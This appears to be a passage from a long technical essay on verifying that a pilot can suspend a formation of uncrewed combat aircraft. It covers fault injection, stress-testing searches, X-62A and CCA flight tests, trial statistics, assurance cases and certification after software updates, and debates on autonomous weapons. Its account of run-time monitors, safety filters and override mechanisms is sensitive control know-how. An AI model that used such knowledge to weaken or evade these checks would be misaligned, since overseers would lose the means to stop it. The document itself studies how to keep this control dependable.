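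The team should also inject faults into the override itself. For example, they could remove the monitor's map, restart the backup autopilot while it is flying the holding circle, and corrupt the first two copies of the suspend command. They should write down the expected result before each run and check the log afterwards to confirm that the fault took effect. If the team freezes a sensor that the software never uses, for instance, the run will look like a success without having tested the response to that fault.

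Nobody can run every combination of faults and conditions. For example, five conditions (flight mode, link quality, weather, pilot workload and failed component) with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A computer can simulate them all overnight, but at ten minutes each they would take about 170 hours on real hardware. Sixteen well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair of values, but only a quarter of the possible sets of three. If Three ignores the command only when it is tracking a target under heavy jamming with a failed position sensor, the sixteen runs have a 25% chance of including that case.

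A search program can instead use each result to choose the next run. The team gives it a score, such as the smallest distance between any two aircraft after a suspension, and the program changes the conditions to make that distance smaller. Suppose the first run leaves 800 metres between Two and Three. Delaying the command to Three by half a second reduces this to 500 metres, and suspending the group during a turn reduces it to 150. The program builds on these changes until it finds a collision or runs out of time. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues described such a method, adaptive stress testing, and applied it to ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their score also favours likely sequences of events, to steer the search away from absurd ones.

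Search works best when results get worse gradually as the tests approach a failure. It would be poor at finding a fault that makes Three ignore the suspend command only during a six-second attack, because a command sent one second before the attack works normally and the result doesn't show that a failure is near. Testers would find that fault much sooner by pressing the switch once in every flight mode.

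Failures found by search are also a poor guide to how often the override fails in service, because the program looked for bad conditions. To estimate the failure rate in service, the team has to weight the failure rate under each condition by how common that condition is. If the override fails in 5% of runs under jamming, and jamming is present for 2% of suspend commands, failures under jamming contribute 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

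### The X-62A: learned software with a pilot aboard

The best-documented flight tests of learned controllers in a fighter used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software could fly it. In December 2022, developers in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme loaded their software into the aircraft (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had planned to use small-scale aircraft first. The X-62A let the team skip that phase and save a year or more, according to a programme manager quoted by GPS Daily.

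AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and a programme of its own, all against simulated opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Between December 2022 and September 2023, ACE made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

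The aircraft had several layers of protection. The team trained and tested the learned software for compliance with safety rules, such as keeping clear of the ground and other aircraft, because formal verification methods for it did not yet exist. Below that was a much older system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, which the team left unchanged. It monitors more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Safety pilots could also disengage the software themselves at any time.

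Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a safety trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. A pilot on board can feel the recovery begin, but the pilot directing the hypothetical formation would see only a delayed symbol and might interrupt a working backup by sending another order.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the learned software but almost none about the override, because the dogfights didn't test the switch. Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights and omits the number of automatic safety trips. Since these trips are also overrides, the most useful figures to publish would be how many occurred and what share ended in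 a clean recovery.

The X-62A's safety pilots sit in the aircraft, so they can disengage the software without a radio link, and they risk their own lives if they miss something. Their presence is a good reason to test new software on such an aircraft first, but it also makes the results hard to apply to Three, which has nobody aboard.

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said of this kind of fight that a person can supervise the AI, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He reasoned that the best pilots need a few tenths of a second to act and software needs far less. This is a strong argument against steering by hand in a dogfight, but a weaker one against vetoing a target or ordering the aircraft home, because those decisions usually allow more time.

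### Trying to break the limits

In September 2024 a different team used the X-62A to test an override directly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a safety filter that mixes the pilot's command with a backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ depends on the remaining safety margin h, which the filter calculates by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state:

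λ = e^(−βh)

β is a positive constant. λ is close to zero when there is plenty of margin, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at zero margin, where the backup has full control. If λ is 0.5 and the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second to the left while the backup commands the same rate to the right, the aircraft doesn't roll.

A human pilot acted as the injected fault by trying to break the limits. In one test the pilot flew towards a boundary, and the filter turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot then tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the filter held the aircraft on its course. The team also tested an altitude floor and ceiling, limits on g-force, and combinations of these. It flew 14 test points in five flights and counted every point as a success.

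The flights still revealed problems. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the filter used a simplified model of the aircraft's response. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard the filter had no limit to prevent.

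A tester who applied the 4 g limit strictly would have recorded failures, so a requirement needs a tolerance, which engineers should set before the flight. The team could have avoided exceeding 4 g by setting the filter's own limit slightly lower. Even if the tests counted as 14 independent successes, they would support a reliability of only about 0.81 at 95% confidence, and they were not repeated trials of one condition.

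The pilot's attempts are good evidence that the filter can hold against a persistent human. Learned software might fail in other ways, such as by sending rapid, contradictory commands that no person would think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers a neural-network controller under a similar filter, but in simulation, using an X-62A model built from flight data. The researchers had to tune the filter before it kept the simulated aircraft within all the limits.

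### Newer flights of learned controllers

In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what X-62A tests still lacked, including real sensors and uncooperative opponents. The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin added a real sensor in April 2026. The learned software used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to find a real T-38 jet and flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The release contains no count of failed attempts or safety trips, so a success rate cannot be calculated.

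In the same month, the school tested improved safety rules that keep the aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. These rules are close to what the commander's line needs, but the announcement includes no results. Lockheed has also tested missile-evasion software on the aircraft, again with test pilots aboard to disengage it (The Aviationist, 2026).

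The Air Force is extending such tests to more aircraft. In July, Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that piloted flights and autonomy tests had recently begun on other F-16s modified for AI control. More aircraft could allow more trials, and differences between them would show up sooner.

### Uncrewed aircraft under a crewed lead

Tests with a crewed leader come closer to the invented formation. On 11 December 2025, the US Navy used autonomy software to fly two BQM-177A target drones at its Point Mugu range in California. The lead aircraft was a virtual F/A-18, and the two opponents were simulated. The leader ordered the drones to defend certain patrol areas, and they responded when the opponents approached, according to Southern Maryland News Net. This showed that software on two real aircraft could accept a task from a leader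 and carry it out beyond the remote operator's sight. The announcement contains no result for an order to stop, and a test with a virtual leader can't reveal problems with a real fighter's radio or cockpit.

In a flight reported in February 2026, an operator at a ground console switched a General Atomics YFQ-42A into autonomy mode and sent it mission-level commands for more than four hours. The YFQ-42A is one of two jets in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to accompany crewed fighters. Taylor relays the company's account of how commands and data passed between the software and the aircraft in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. The account is good evidence that the link and the software worked together for a long flight, but it doesn't cover whether the operator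 cancelled a command partway through or switched the autonomy off at a difficult moment.

Weapon release has a clearer public record. In July 2026 the other jet, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an inert missile at a digital target. The Air Force had first carried inert weapons on the aircraft to check how it handled, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a human operator still decides whether to release a weapon. Under that arrangement, losing the link to the operator should prevent a shot. But a successful release shows only that the aircraft carries out a command to fire. Testing the veto would require the operator to withhold or withdraw permission when the software would otherwise fire, and the Air Force's account describes no such test.

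Crewed fighters flew beside both CCA types during the summer of 2026 but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot sent high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A, which worked out its own manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Anduril had already taken this work through software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing. ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force will use the data for further software integration and developmental testing. The flight is the closest public match to the invented pilot's job, though with one uncrewed aircraft instead of four. Neither account includes an abort, an override or a response time.

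Larger groups are only starting to fly together. Boeing's MQ-28 operated with F-35s, F-15EXs and several other types at a Pacific exercise in June 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing’s MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft in Valiant Shield* (2026), but the published goals concerned integration and tactics. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that CCAs would join Emerald Flag, a Florida exercise focused on airborne networks and command and control. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s have since flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to take part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*. Báo Mới's *UAV trợ chiến Mỹ tự bay gần 2.900 km* reports that the Air Force confirmed the deployment on 3 December, so any results are still to come. The exercise would be a good setting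 for a group-wide suspend test because it puts four uncrewed aircraft among crewed fighters on a busy network.

Developers may have tested stopping these aircraft without publishing the results. Test ranges have strict rules for flight termination, and developers have little reason to advertise how their aircraft respond to an abort. But outsiders can conclude only that the aircraft accept tasks. These flights don't prove controllability, because accepting a task doesn't show that an operator can override the aircraft.

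### The crash of April 2026

A YFQ-42A was lost in a crash shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. According to Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, changed the software and resumed flying. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

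The published findings don't cover whether an operator tried to intervene or could have. Just after take-off, an aircraft is low and has little time to recover, so even a suspend command that worked perfectly might not have helped. The invented requirement excludes take-off for this reason, so take-off needs some other protection.

The accident also exposes a weakness in any override that hands control to the autopilot. If Three's autopilot had the wrong weight for the aircraft, disconnecting the learned planner would leave the faulty component flying the aircraft. Hardware-in-the-loop tests should give the autopilot incorrect values for fuel, payload and balance. The team should also repeat the suspend test after a simulated weapon release, when the aircraft is suddenly lighter.

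### Why flights alone won't supply 299 successes

The Guardrails team completed 14 test points in five flights, or 2.8 per flight. At that rate, the hypothetical formation would need 107 flights to collect the 299 successes required to demonstrate a 0.99 success probability at 95% confidence. With five aircraft per flight, that is 535 individual sorties, compared with 21 in the whole ACE dogfighting project.

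Pressing the switch six times per flight would reduce the total to 50 formation flights, but trials in the same flight are not independent. If results within a flight are even slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1), six trials count as only four independent ones, and the team needs 75 flights.

The team might also see a failure after completing most of the trials. A formation with a true reliability of 0.999, which means a tenth of the failures the requirement allows, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. The engineers would then have to find and correct the fault, and the earlier successes would apply only to the old version of the software. The cases that worry the authority most, such as a failed sensor during heavy jamming near other aircraft, may also be too dangerous to fly.

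A better plan is to run the large number of tests in simulation and use flights to check the simulator. Suppose the team chooses 30 suspensions that it can fly safely. Before each flight, the simulator predicts a range that should contain the time from command to turn in 90% of cases. If the simulator is sound, about 27 of the 30 measured times will fall inside their ranges. If only 21 do, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, because a sound one would do so badly in only about one in 500 such campaigns.

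The team can then correct the model or allow for the error. If real aircraft start their turns up to 0.3 seconds later than predicted, the team can add 0.3 seconds to every simulated time. A simulated response of 0.25 seconds would then become 0.55 seconds and exceed the 0.5-second limit for execution. Correcting the model is better, but the team must check the corrected model on new flights, because a model adjusted to fit 30 flights will agree with those flights.

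Experience with learned controllers shows why these checks are necessary. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a company account of its X-62A work, describes software that closed in too aggressively for a gunshot in real flight. Engineers fixed this by adding the pilots' advice on closing speed to its training. The interceptor researchers trained their controller on 40 to 50 updates per second, although earlier flight tests had supplied only 10 to 20. A simulator that updates too often would make an override look faster than it is in flight.

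Even if the simulator agrees with all 30 flights, it could still be seriously wrong in up to 9.5% of cases. The agreement also covers only the speeds, weights and link conditions that the team flew. Engineers can use 10,000 simulated suspensions to look for rare faults, but not to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when the simulator's own error rate may be as high as 9.5%.

Flights that deliberately provoke an override also need enough margin to recover if the override fails. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out safety requirements for a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies one aircraft back into formation with another. Under the plan, the team simulates every scenario before flying it and keeps the aircraft well inside its normal limits, so that a safety pilot has time to recover if the network and its monitor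 both fail. The formation's team could leave a similar margin by placing the commander's line for the test several kilometres before the real edge of the range.

### Official guidance and the pressure to field quickly

US guidance separates developmental testing, which checks whether a system's design meets its specification, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary units can use the system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including tests against adversaries who adapt. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued manuals on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoDM 5000.101) and on validating the models and simulations that support such tests (DoDM 5000.102). A guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems followed in February 2025. A programme still has to derive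 the number of override trials from its own requirements.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing for the whole Pentagon to cut its staff from about 94 to 46, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately. Flight tests can continue because the services' own test centres carry them out, but the cut leaves fewer people outside the services to question a test plan that omits failed links.

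The Air Force is collecting test data earlier. In July 2026, a unit flew YFQ-44As alongside crewed aircraft in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base and practised refuelling, loading and relaunching them, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Staff from the Air Force's operational test centre observed, and the centre's commander said such exercises can supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

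There is a good case for early exercises with ordinary crews. These crews use equipment in ways its designers don't expect, and faults are cheaper to correct before the Air Force has bought hundreds of aircraft. The service wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032, and waiting for a perfect test record could leave pilots flying into danger that an uncrewed aircraft might have faced instead.

The argument against this approach is that exercises run to develop tactics seldom test the override, because the commander wants the aircraft to complete the mission and stopping them all halfway through would spoil the scenario. Fast fielding also multiplies the consequences of a software fault, because every aircraft with the same software has it.

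The two aims conflict less than they seem to. If the Air Force ended each exercise flight with one unannounced suspend command and recorded every result, including the failures, it would gather realistic trials at little extra cost. The test centre, not the unit flying the exercise, should choose when to send the command.

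## Judging the evidence and keeping it valid after updates

After a few dozen flights, the developer of the invented formation has a hazard analysis, a proof about the mode logic, measurements of the radio link, results from pilots in a simulator, and flight logs. Different teams produced this evidence, often with different versions of the software. The authority has to decide whether, taken together, it supports the claim that the pilot can stop four aircraft.

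An assurance case helps with that decision. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. The developer writes down one top claim and divides it into smaller claims until a test, proof or calculation can support each one directly. Many engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

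### A short case for the suspend switch

The top claim is that, with software release 12, the pilot can suspend the tasks of all four uncrewed aircraft within 10 seconds, with a probability of at least 0.99, under the test plan's conditions. The first five sub-claims follow the stages of the latency budget, and the sixth covers what happens afterwards. All the evidence in the table is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
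|---|---|---|
| The warning appears within 0.5 s | 2,995 bench runs, none late | The bench sent one warning at a time, but in combat dozens compete for the screen |
| The pilot reaches for the switch within 7 s | 59 pilots, one unannounced simulator fault each, none late | The pilots were rested and nobody was shooting at them |
| The fighter registers the command within 1 s | 2,995 presses of the switch, none late | Technicians pressed it with bare hands, sitting still |
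| The last aircraft receives the command within 1 s | 2,995 commands over 20 days of interference, none late | The interference came from one direction |
| All four stop their task and begin to turn within 0.5 s | A proof of the mode logic, 2,995 hardware-in-the-loop runs and 30 flights that agreed with the simulator | The planner can write to the mode logic's memory |
| The holding circle stays safe until someone releases the aircraft | Fuel calculations and an airspace clearance | An air-defence battery moves within range |

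There is too little evidence on the pilots to support the top claim. It takes 498 successes to support the 0.994 that the requirement allots to them, and 59 support only 0.95. The failure probabilities that the evidence can't rule out add up to 0.054 (0.001 for each of the four technical stages, plus 0.05 for the pilots), so the case supports about 0.946 for the whole chain. The joint confidence in even that figure may be as low as 75%. The developer can test more pilots or lower the claim. An authority might well accept 0.94 if the on-board monitor covers the worst hazards, but it should do so knowingly.

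Safety engineers call the doubts in the right-hand column defeaters. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute divided them into three kinds. Some contradict the claim itself, such as a log in which Three took 14 seconds to stop. Others are reasons to distrust the evidence, such as clocks on the test bench that had drifted. The rest are reasons why sound evidence may not support the claim. For example, technicians pressed the switch in the bench tests, but in flight a pilot pulling 5 g would have to press it, so more bench runs would not resolve the doubt.

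Writing the doubts down helps guard against the bias of the people who write the case, who usually believe that the system is safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and they missed a hot-air duct close to the fuel system. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open when it handed over its part of the work. Such gaps can be harder to see in a long document with a tidy structure.

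### AMLAS, SACE and TS 8200

The case for the switch contains very little about the learned components, because the override bypasses them. The pilot still relies on them when the override is off. If the perception software mislabelled every tenth radio mast, the pilot would have to use the switch often.

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published a method for this part of the argument, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces a piece of the assurance case.

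| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to supply | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirement that falls on the component, and where it will operate | Don't label civilian masts as air-defence radars, over land, by day and night |
| Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness | At most 1 mast in 1,000 mislabelled, including in haze |
| Data | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Masts from the region, including recent types |
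| Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training method, with internal tests | A comparison of three candidate networks |
| Verification | Tests independent of the developers, on data they have not used | A separate team's images of 3,000 masts |
| Deployment | Tests in the whole system, and checks that the assumptions still hold in use | An alert when the camera image is unlike the training data |

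York's second method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), followed in 2022 and covers the whole system, with AMLAS handling the learned components inside it. The developer describes the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios in it, defines a concept for operating safely in them and derives safety requirements from that concept. The developer then shows that the design meets these requirements, looks for new failures that the design introduces, plans for operation outside the intended context and verifies the result. Planning for operation outside the context is the step most relevant to overrides. The developer would have to explain what keeps Three safe when it flies into heavier jamming than the test plan covers.

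Both methods concern safety in general, so a developer could complete every stage without timing any pilots, unless the hazard analysis had produced a requirement for the switch. AMLAS was also designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its data stage is a poor fit for a manoeuvre controller that learns by trial and error, and in 2025 York researchers proposed an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, for that kind of training.

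ISO/IEC TS 8200, which deals with control itself, divides the verification of controllability into functional and non-functional testing. In ordinary engineering usage, a functional test of the suspend command checks that it stops the task, and a non-functional test measures how quickly, reliably and securely it does so. A separate part on validation includes "retrospective validation", a term that other industries use for judging a system already in service by the records of its use. Annexes give example documentation for the output of verification and validation. Systems that continue to learn have their own controllability requirements, which is sensible because their changes in service can invalidate earlier test results.

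TS 8200 and York's methods complement each other. TS 8200 supplies the property to demonstrate, SACE connects it to hazards, and AMLAS deals with the components that make an override necessary. Fraunhofer VVS's *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, a May 2020 position paper by the German Fraunhofer institutes that work on defence, proposes a similar "trust assurance case" for weapons. A state body with staff trained in law and ethics would examine the case, run its own tests, and qualify the separate modules and the complete system. The case would also have to cover the settings the armed forces choose for each mission and any assumption that operators have had the right training.

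### An assessor's checklist

Five faults are common enough that an assessor should look for them before reading the argument closely. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Example | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from another version | The pilots tested release 11, and the aircraft fly release 12 | A code computed from the installed software, to compare with the code in each test log |
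| Announced tests | The briefing told pilots to expect a planner fault | The briefing notes, and separate results for each pilot's first unannounced fault |
| Means in place of percentiles | 95% of commands take 0.3 s and 5% take 4 s, so the mean is 0.49 s | The share of commands that miss the 1-second limit, with lost commands counted as late |
| Components tested singly | Each aircraft stops by itself, but Two and Four collide when they close the gap left by Three | Logs from all four aircraft for the same suspension |
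| A "safe state" that is unsafe in the mission | The holding circle was harmless over the test range and lies within reach of enemy missiles in use | A check of the holding areas before every mission, and someone with authority to move them |

A supplier who reports only the mean delay may be perfectly honest, as most network tools display the average first.

The assessor should also ask how many runs the team started and why it discarded any. It helps to pick ten suspensions at random from the raw logs and recalculate the times by hand.

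### What a change does to old evidence

Suppose the authority approves release 12, and a month later the developer retrains the planner to recognise a new type of jammer. The switch, the radio and the autopilot are unchanged. Some of the old evidence still holds, and the developer has to work out which.

| Change | Evidence it can void | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained planner | Tests of how the group reacts when one aircraft leaves; pilot trials, if the new planner's mistakes look different | Link measurements; the proof of the mode logic, if the planner still can't reach its memory or occupy its processor |
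| A new type of aircraft | Turn distances, holding areas, antenna coverage and execution times | Pilot trials, if the display and the warning distance are unchanged |
| A new radio or relay | Delays, losses, false expiries and the latency budget | Tests of the autopilot and of the monitor's calculations |

Repeating every test after each update is cautious, but it quickly becomes impractical. The 299 complete trials needed to show a reliability of 0.99 take about 50 flying hours. A developer who updated the software every week and repeated the trials each time would need about 2,600 flying hours a year.

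Mixed versions increase the number of trials further. If three releases are in service, four interchangeable aircraft can carry them in 15 different mixtures. With two versions of the fighter's display and two of the radio, there are 60 combinations, which require 17,940 trials at 299 each. A rule that all four aircraft must carry the same release cuts this to 12 combinations and 3,588 trials. The aircraft could enforce the rule themselves by comparing version numbers before take-off and blocking any unapproved combination. However, one aircraft with an overdue update may then ground the formation.

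Small updates can also add up to a loss of reliability that no single test detects. If each update raises the failure rate by 0.0005, twenty of them reduce reliability from 0.999 to 0.989, which is below the requirement. The developer should therefore compare each release with the version the authority originally approved, as well as with its predecessor.

Fraunhofer VVS proposed in a 2020 paper that the learned parts should be fully trained, and the algorithms fixed, before a state body examines them, which would keep the evidence valid. But Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE, one of the institutes behind the paper, told Dickmann in a June 2026 interview that continuous retraining is essential because outdated models perform worse. He wants standard development processes to include records of where training data came from, who is responsible for them and how the developer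 protects them against contamination. He also said that one large German drone programme had failed because approval had not been considered from the start. Koch didn't name the programme, but his description fits the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone that Germany abandoned in 2013 because it was difficult to certify.

### Approving the change instead of the whole system

In an August 2026 white paper from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, Sofia and colleagues call the mismatch between certification and updates the "lifecycle paradox". Air forces buy platforms to use for decades, but the software on them has to change within days, and AI models sometimes within hours. An aircraft certified in 2025 may have to carry a model trained on data from 2040 without being recertified from scratch.

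Their remedy is incremental certification, in which a change to one module reopens only the parts of the assurance case that depend on it. This needs links from each requirement to its design, code, tests and claims, so that a tool can list what a change affects. For the retrained planner, the list would include the group tests but not the link measurements. A person would still have to approve the result, because somebody must be accountable for it.

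Some of the tools needed for incremental certification already exist. A framework called the Evidential Tool Bus can produce a dated record each time a developer patches the software, and product-line analysis can identify which combinations of versions are compatible. Sofia and colleagues rate both at technology readiness levels 5 to 6 out of 9, based on civilian use. They want defence companies and certification authorities to demonstrate incremental certification from end to end between 2027 and 2029. Because fortiss offers several of the tools, it has an interest in this plan, but its white paper acknowledges that only an authority can establish whether the method meets certification requirements in practice.

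The weak point is the list of what a change affects, because it contains only the dependencies somebody recorded. If nobody recorded that the new planner uses more processor time, the tool will leave the override's execution time off the list. A short series of complete suspensions on the bench after every update, say 59, would catch large faults of this kind even when the dependency wasn't recorded.

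A regulator could also approve changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices that contain AI. Under its guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing its intended changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. For the formation, such a plan might permit retraining the planner if the mode logic stays the same and the group tests pass, and require a full review for any other change. This approach suits predictable improvements, but it would help less when an enemy does something new and the air force wants a change the plan doesn't cover.

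Evidence can also come from the system's operation in service. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses "safety performance indicators", measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. The obvious indicator for the top claim is the share of suspensions that take longer than 10 seconds. If three of the first 20 suspensions after an update were late, the claimed 0.99 probability of suspending on time would almost certainly be false, since a system that met it would have three or more late suspensions in only about one in 1,000 such samples.

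Such monitoring detects a fault only after it has occurred, and the worst failures are the least likely to be reported. For example, a suspension that fails under jamming may leave no message. The aircraft should therefore store its own log for collection after landing, and the team should count an aircraft that never returns as a failure until it knows otherwise. Sofia and colleagues point out that the assurance argument also becomes outdated if monitoring data or updates can't get through.

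They place tests of override, intervention and abort mechanisms with real operators among the long-term goals, for 2029 to 2030. They argue that the tools for explanation and assurance have to come first, because operators can't meaningfully override a decision they can't inspect. They add that the command must get through on the link in use, or the study will test an interface that fails as soon as someone jams the link. This order makes sense for the final validation but would be a mistake for the first trials. A simulator study costs little compared with a certification system, and if pilots need 12 seconds instead of 7, the developer will want to know before building everything else around the shorter time.

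### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

The Ethical AI Demonstrator is the best-known German attempt to put operators in front of such a system. Airbus Defence and Space commissioned it from Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI Solutions. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021), its goal is to lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) describes a demonstrator in which the user plays the operator of the sensors on an uncrewed aircraft flying ahead. The user has to find, identify and track enemy vehicles, both with and without the AI's help. The AI highlights vehicles on the screen and labels each with its type and a level of certainty. For each vehicle, the user can open a magnified image, see which features the AI relied on and which sensor decided the classification,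 and check the target against the rules of engagement.

The scenario is designed to make this hard. In *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, slides for a March 2023 meeting of the German working group, Koch and Grohs set it around real Swiss towns. The enemy is gathering SA-22 launchers, which are truck-mounted air-defence weapons, while friendly units move through the same area. The launchers may be under tarpaulins and come in several camouflage patterns. Many civilian and friendly trucks resemble them, and some SA-22s are mounted on trucks of German origin.

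The demonstrator lets officers experience the stress and limits of AI-supported targeting, and helps engineers collect ethical requirements. According to FCAS Forum, it led to a discussion at the same meeting about whether an AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it, and which decisions politicians should allow an AI to make.

The working group discussed version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023. The published accounts cover the scenario, the dialogue and the discussions, but include no error rates, decision times or comparison between users with and without the AI. They are therefore evidence of what the designers want, but not of how operators behave. The design would suit a proper trial because the same task already exists with and without the AI. The team would need to add some confident but wrong labels and publish how often officers rejected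 them. This trial would still only cover approval of a target, so a separate one would have to test whether the operator can stop an aircraft already on its way.

### Whether controllability is enough

Even if the assurance case succeeds and the pilot can stop all four aircraft in time, people still disagree about whether an air force may let the aircraft attack by themselves.

Koch regards controllability as indispensable and calls the military use of technically uncontrollable technology "immoral per se". However, he doesn't demand that a person approve every action. In his view, fully automated weapons on uncrewed platforms can be justifiable, and sometimes necessary, as long as the design guarantees that a particular person is always responsible. Some rules built into the system beforehand would be simple, such as a no-fly zone or a lock that blocks automated firing after any tampering.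 Others need a threshold. For example, the system may not attack automatically unless the probability that the target is a combatant exceeds a set value.

He acknowledges that software can't currently judge proportionality, the legal duty to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. He also acknowledges that a 98% threshold could imply that two civilians in every 100 attacks are acceptable.

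The figure in real use could be much worse than in the test. For example, software might recognise 98% of launchers and mistake 2% of other trucks for launchers. If half the trucks in a test are launchers, 98% of its "launcher" labels are right, but on a road where one truck in 100 is a launcher, only a third are right. A threshold that satisfied the authority in the test would then permit attacks on ordinary trucks, even though the software had not changed.

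Critics object to handing over the decision at all. Article 36, a British campaign group, has argued since 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Their main objection, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, is that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. That person can hardly weigh the harm to civilians without knowing the circumstances of the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Fraunhofer VVS also discourage autonomous systems that target humans directly, so the two sides are closer on this point than they sound.

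Another objection is that a pilot could be blamed for a design fault. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, and that the system's behaviour should be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. A pilot with 7 seconds to catch a wrong label has the authority to intervene but perhaps not the ability. Results from operator trials are relevant here because they measure how much the pilot can actually prevent.

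Defenders of automation reply that people are sometimes too slow, which is convincing for defence against incoming weapons but much less so for attacks on vehicles. Fraunhofer VVS give the example of a large drone swarm, against which nobody could select targets one at a time. By the figures that Koch and Grohs list, an SA-22 launches about 4 to 6 seconds after it acquires a target, which is less than the pilot's 7 seconds, so an uncrewed aircraft should be able to turn away without asking. But the launcher needs about five minutes to get ready to fire, and a person could use much of that time to look at the picture and decide whether to attack the launcher.

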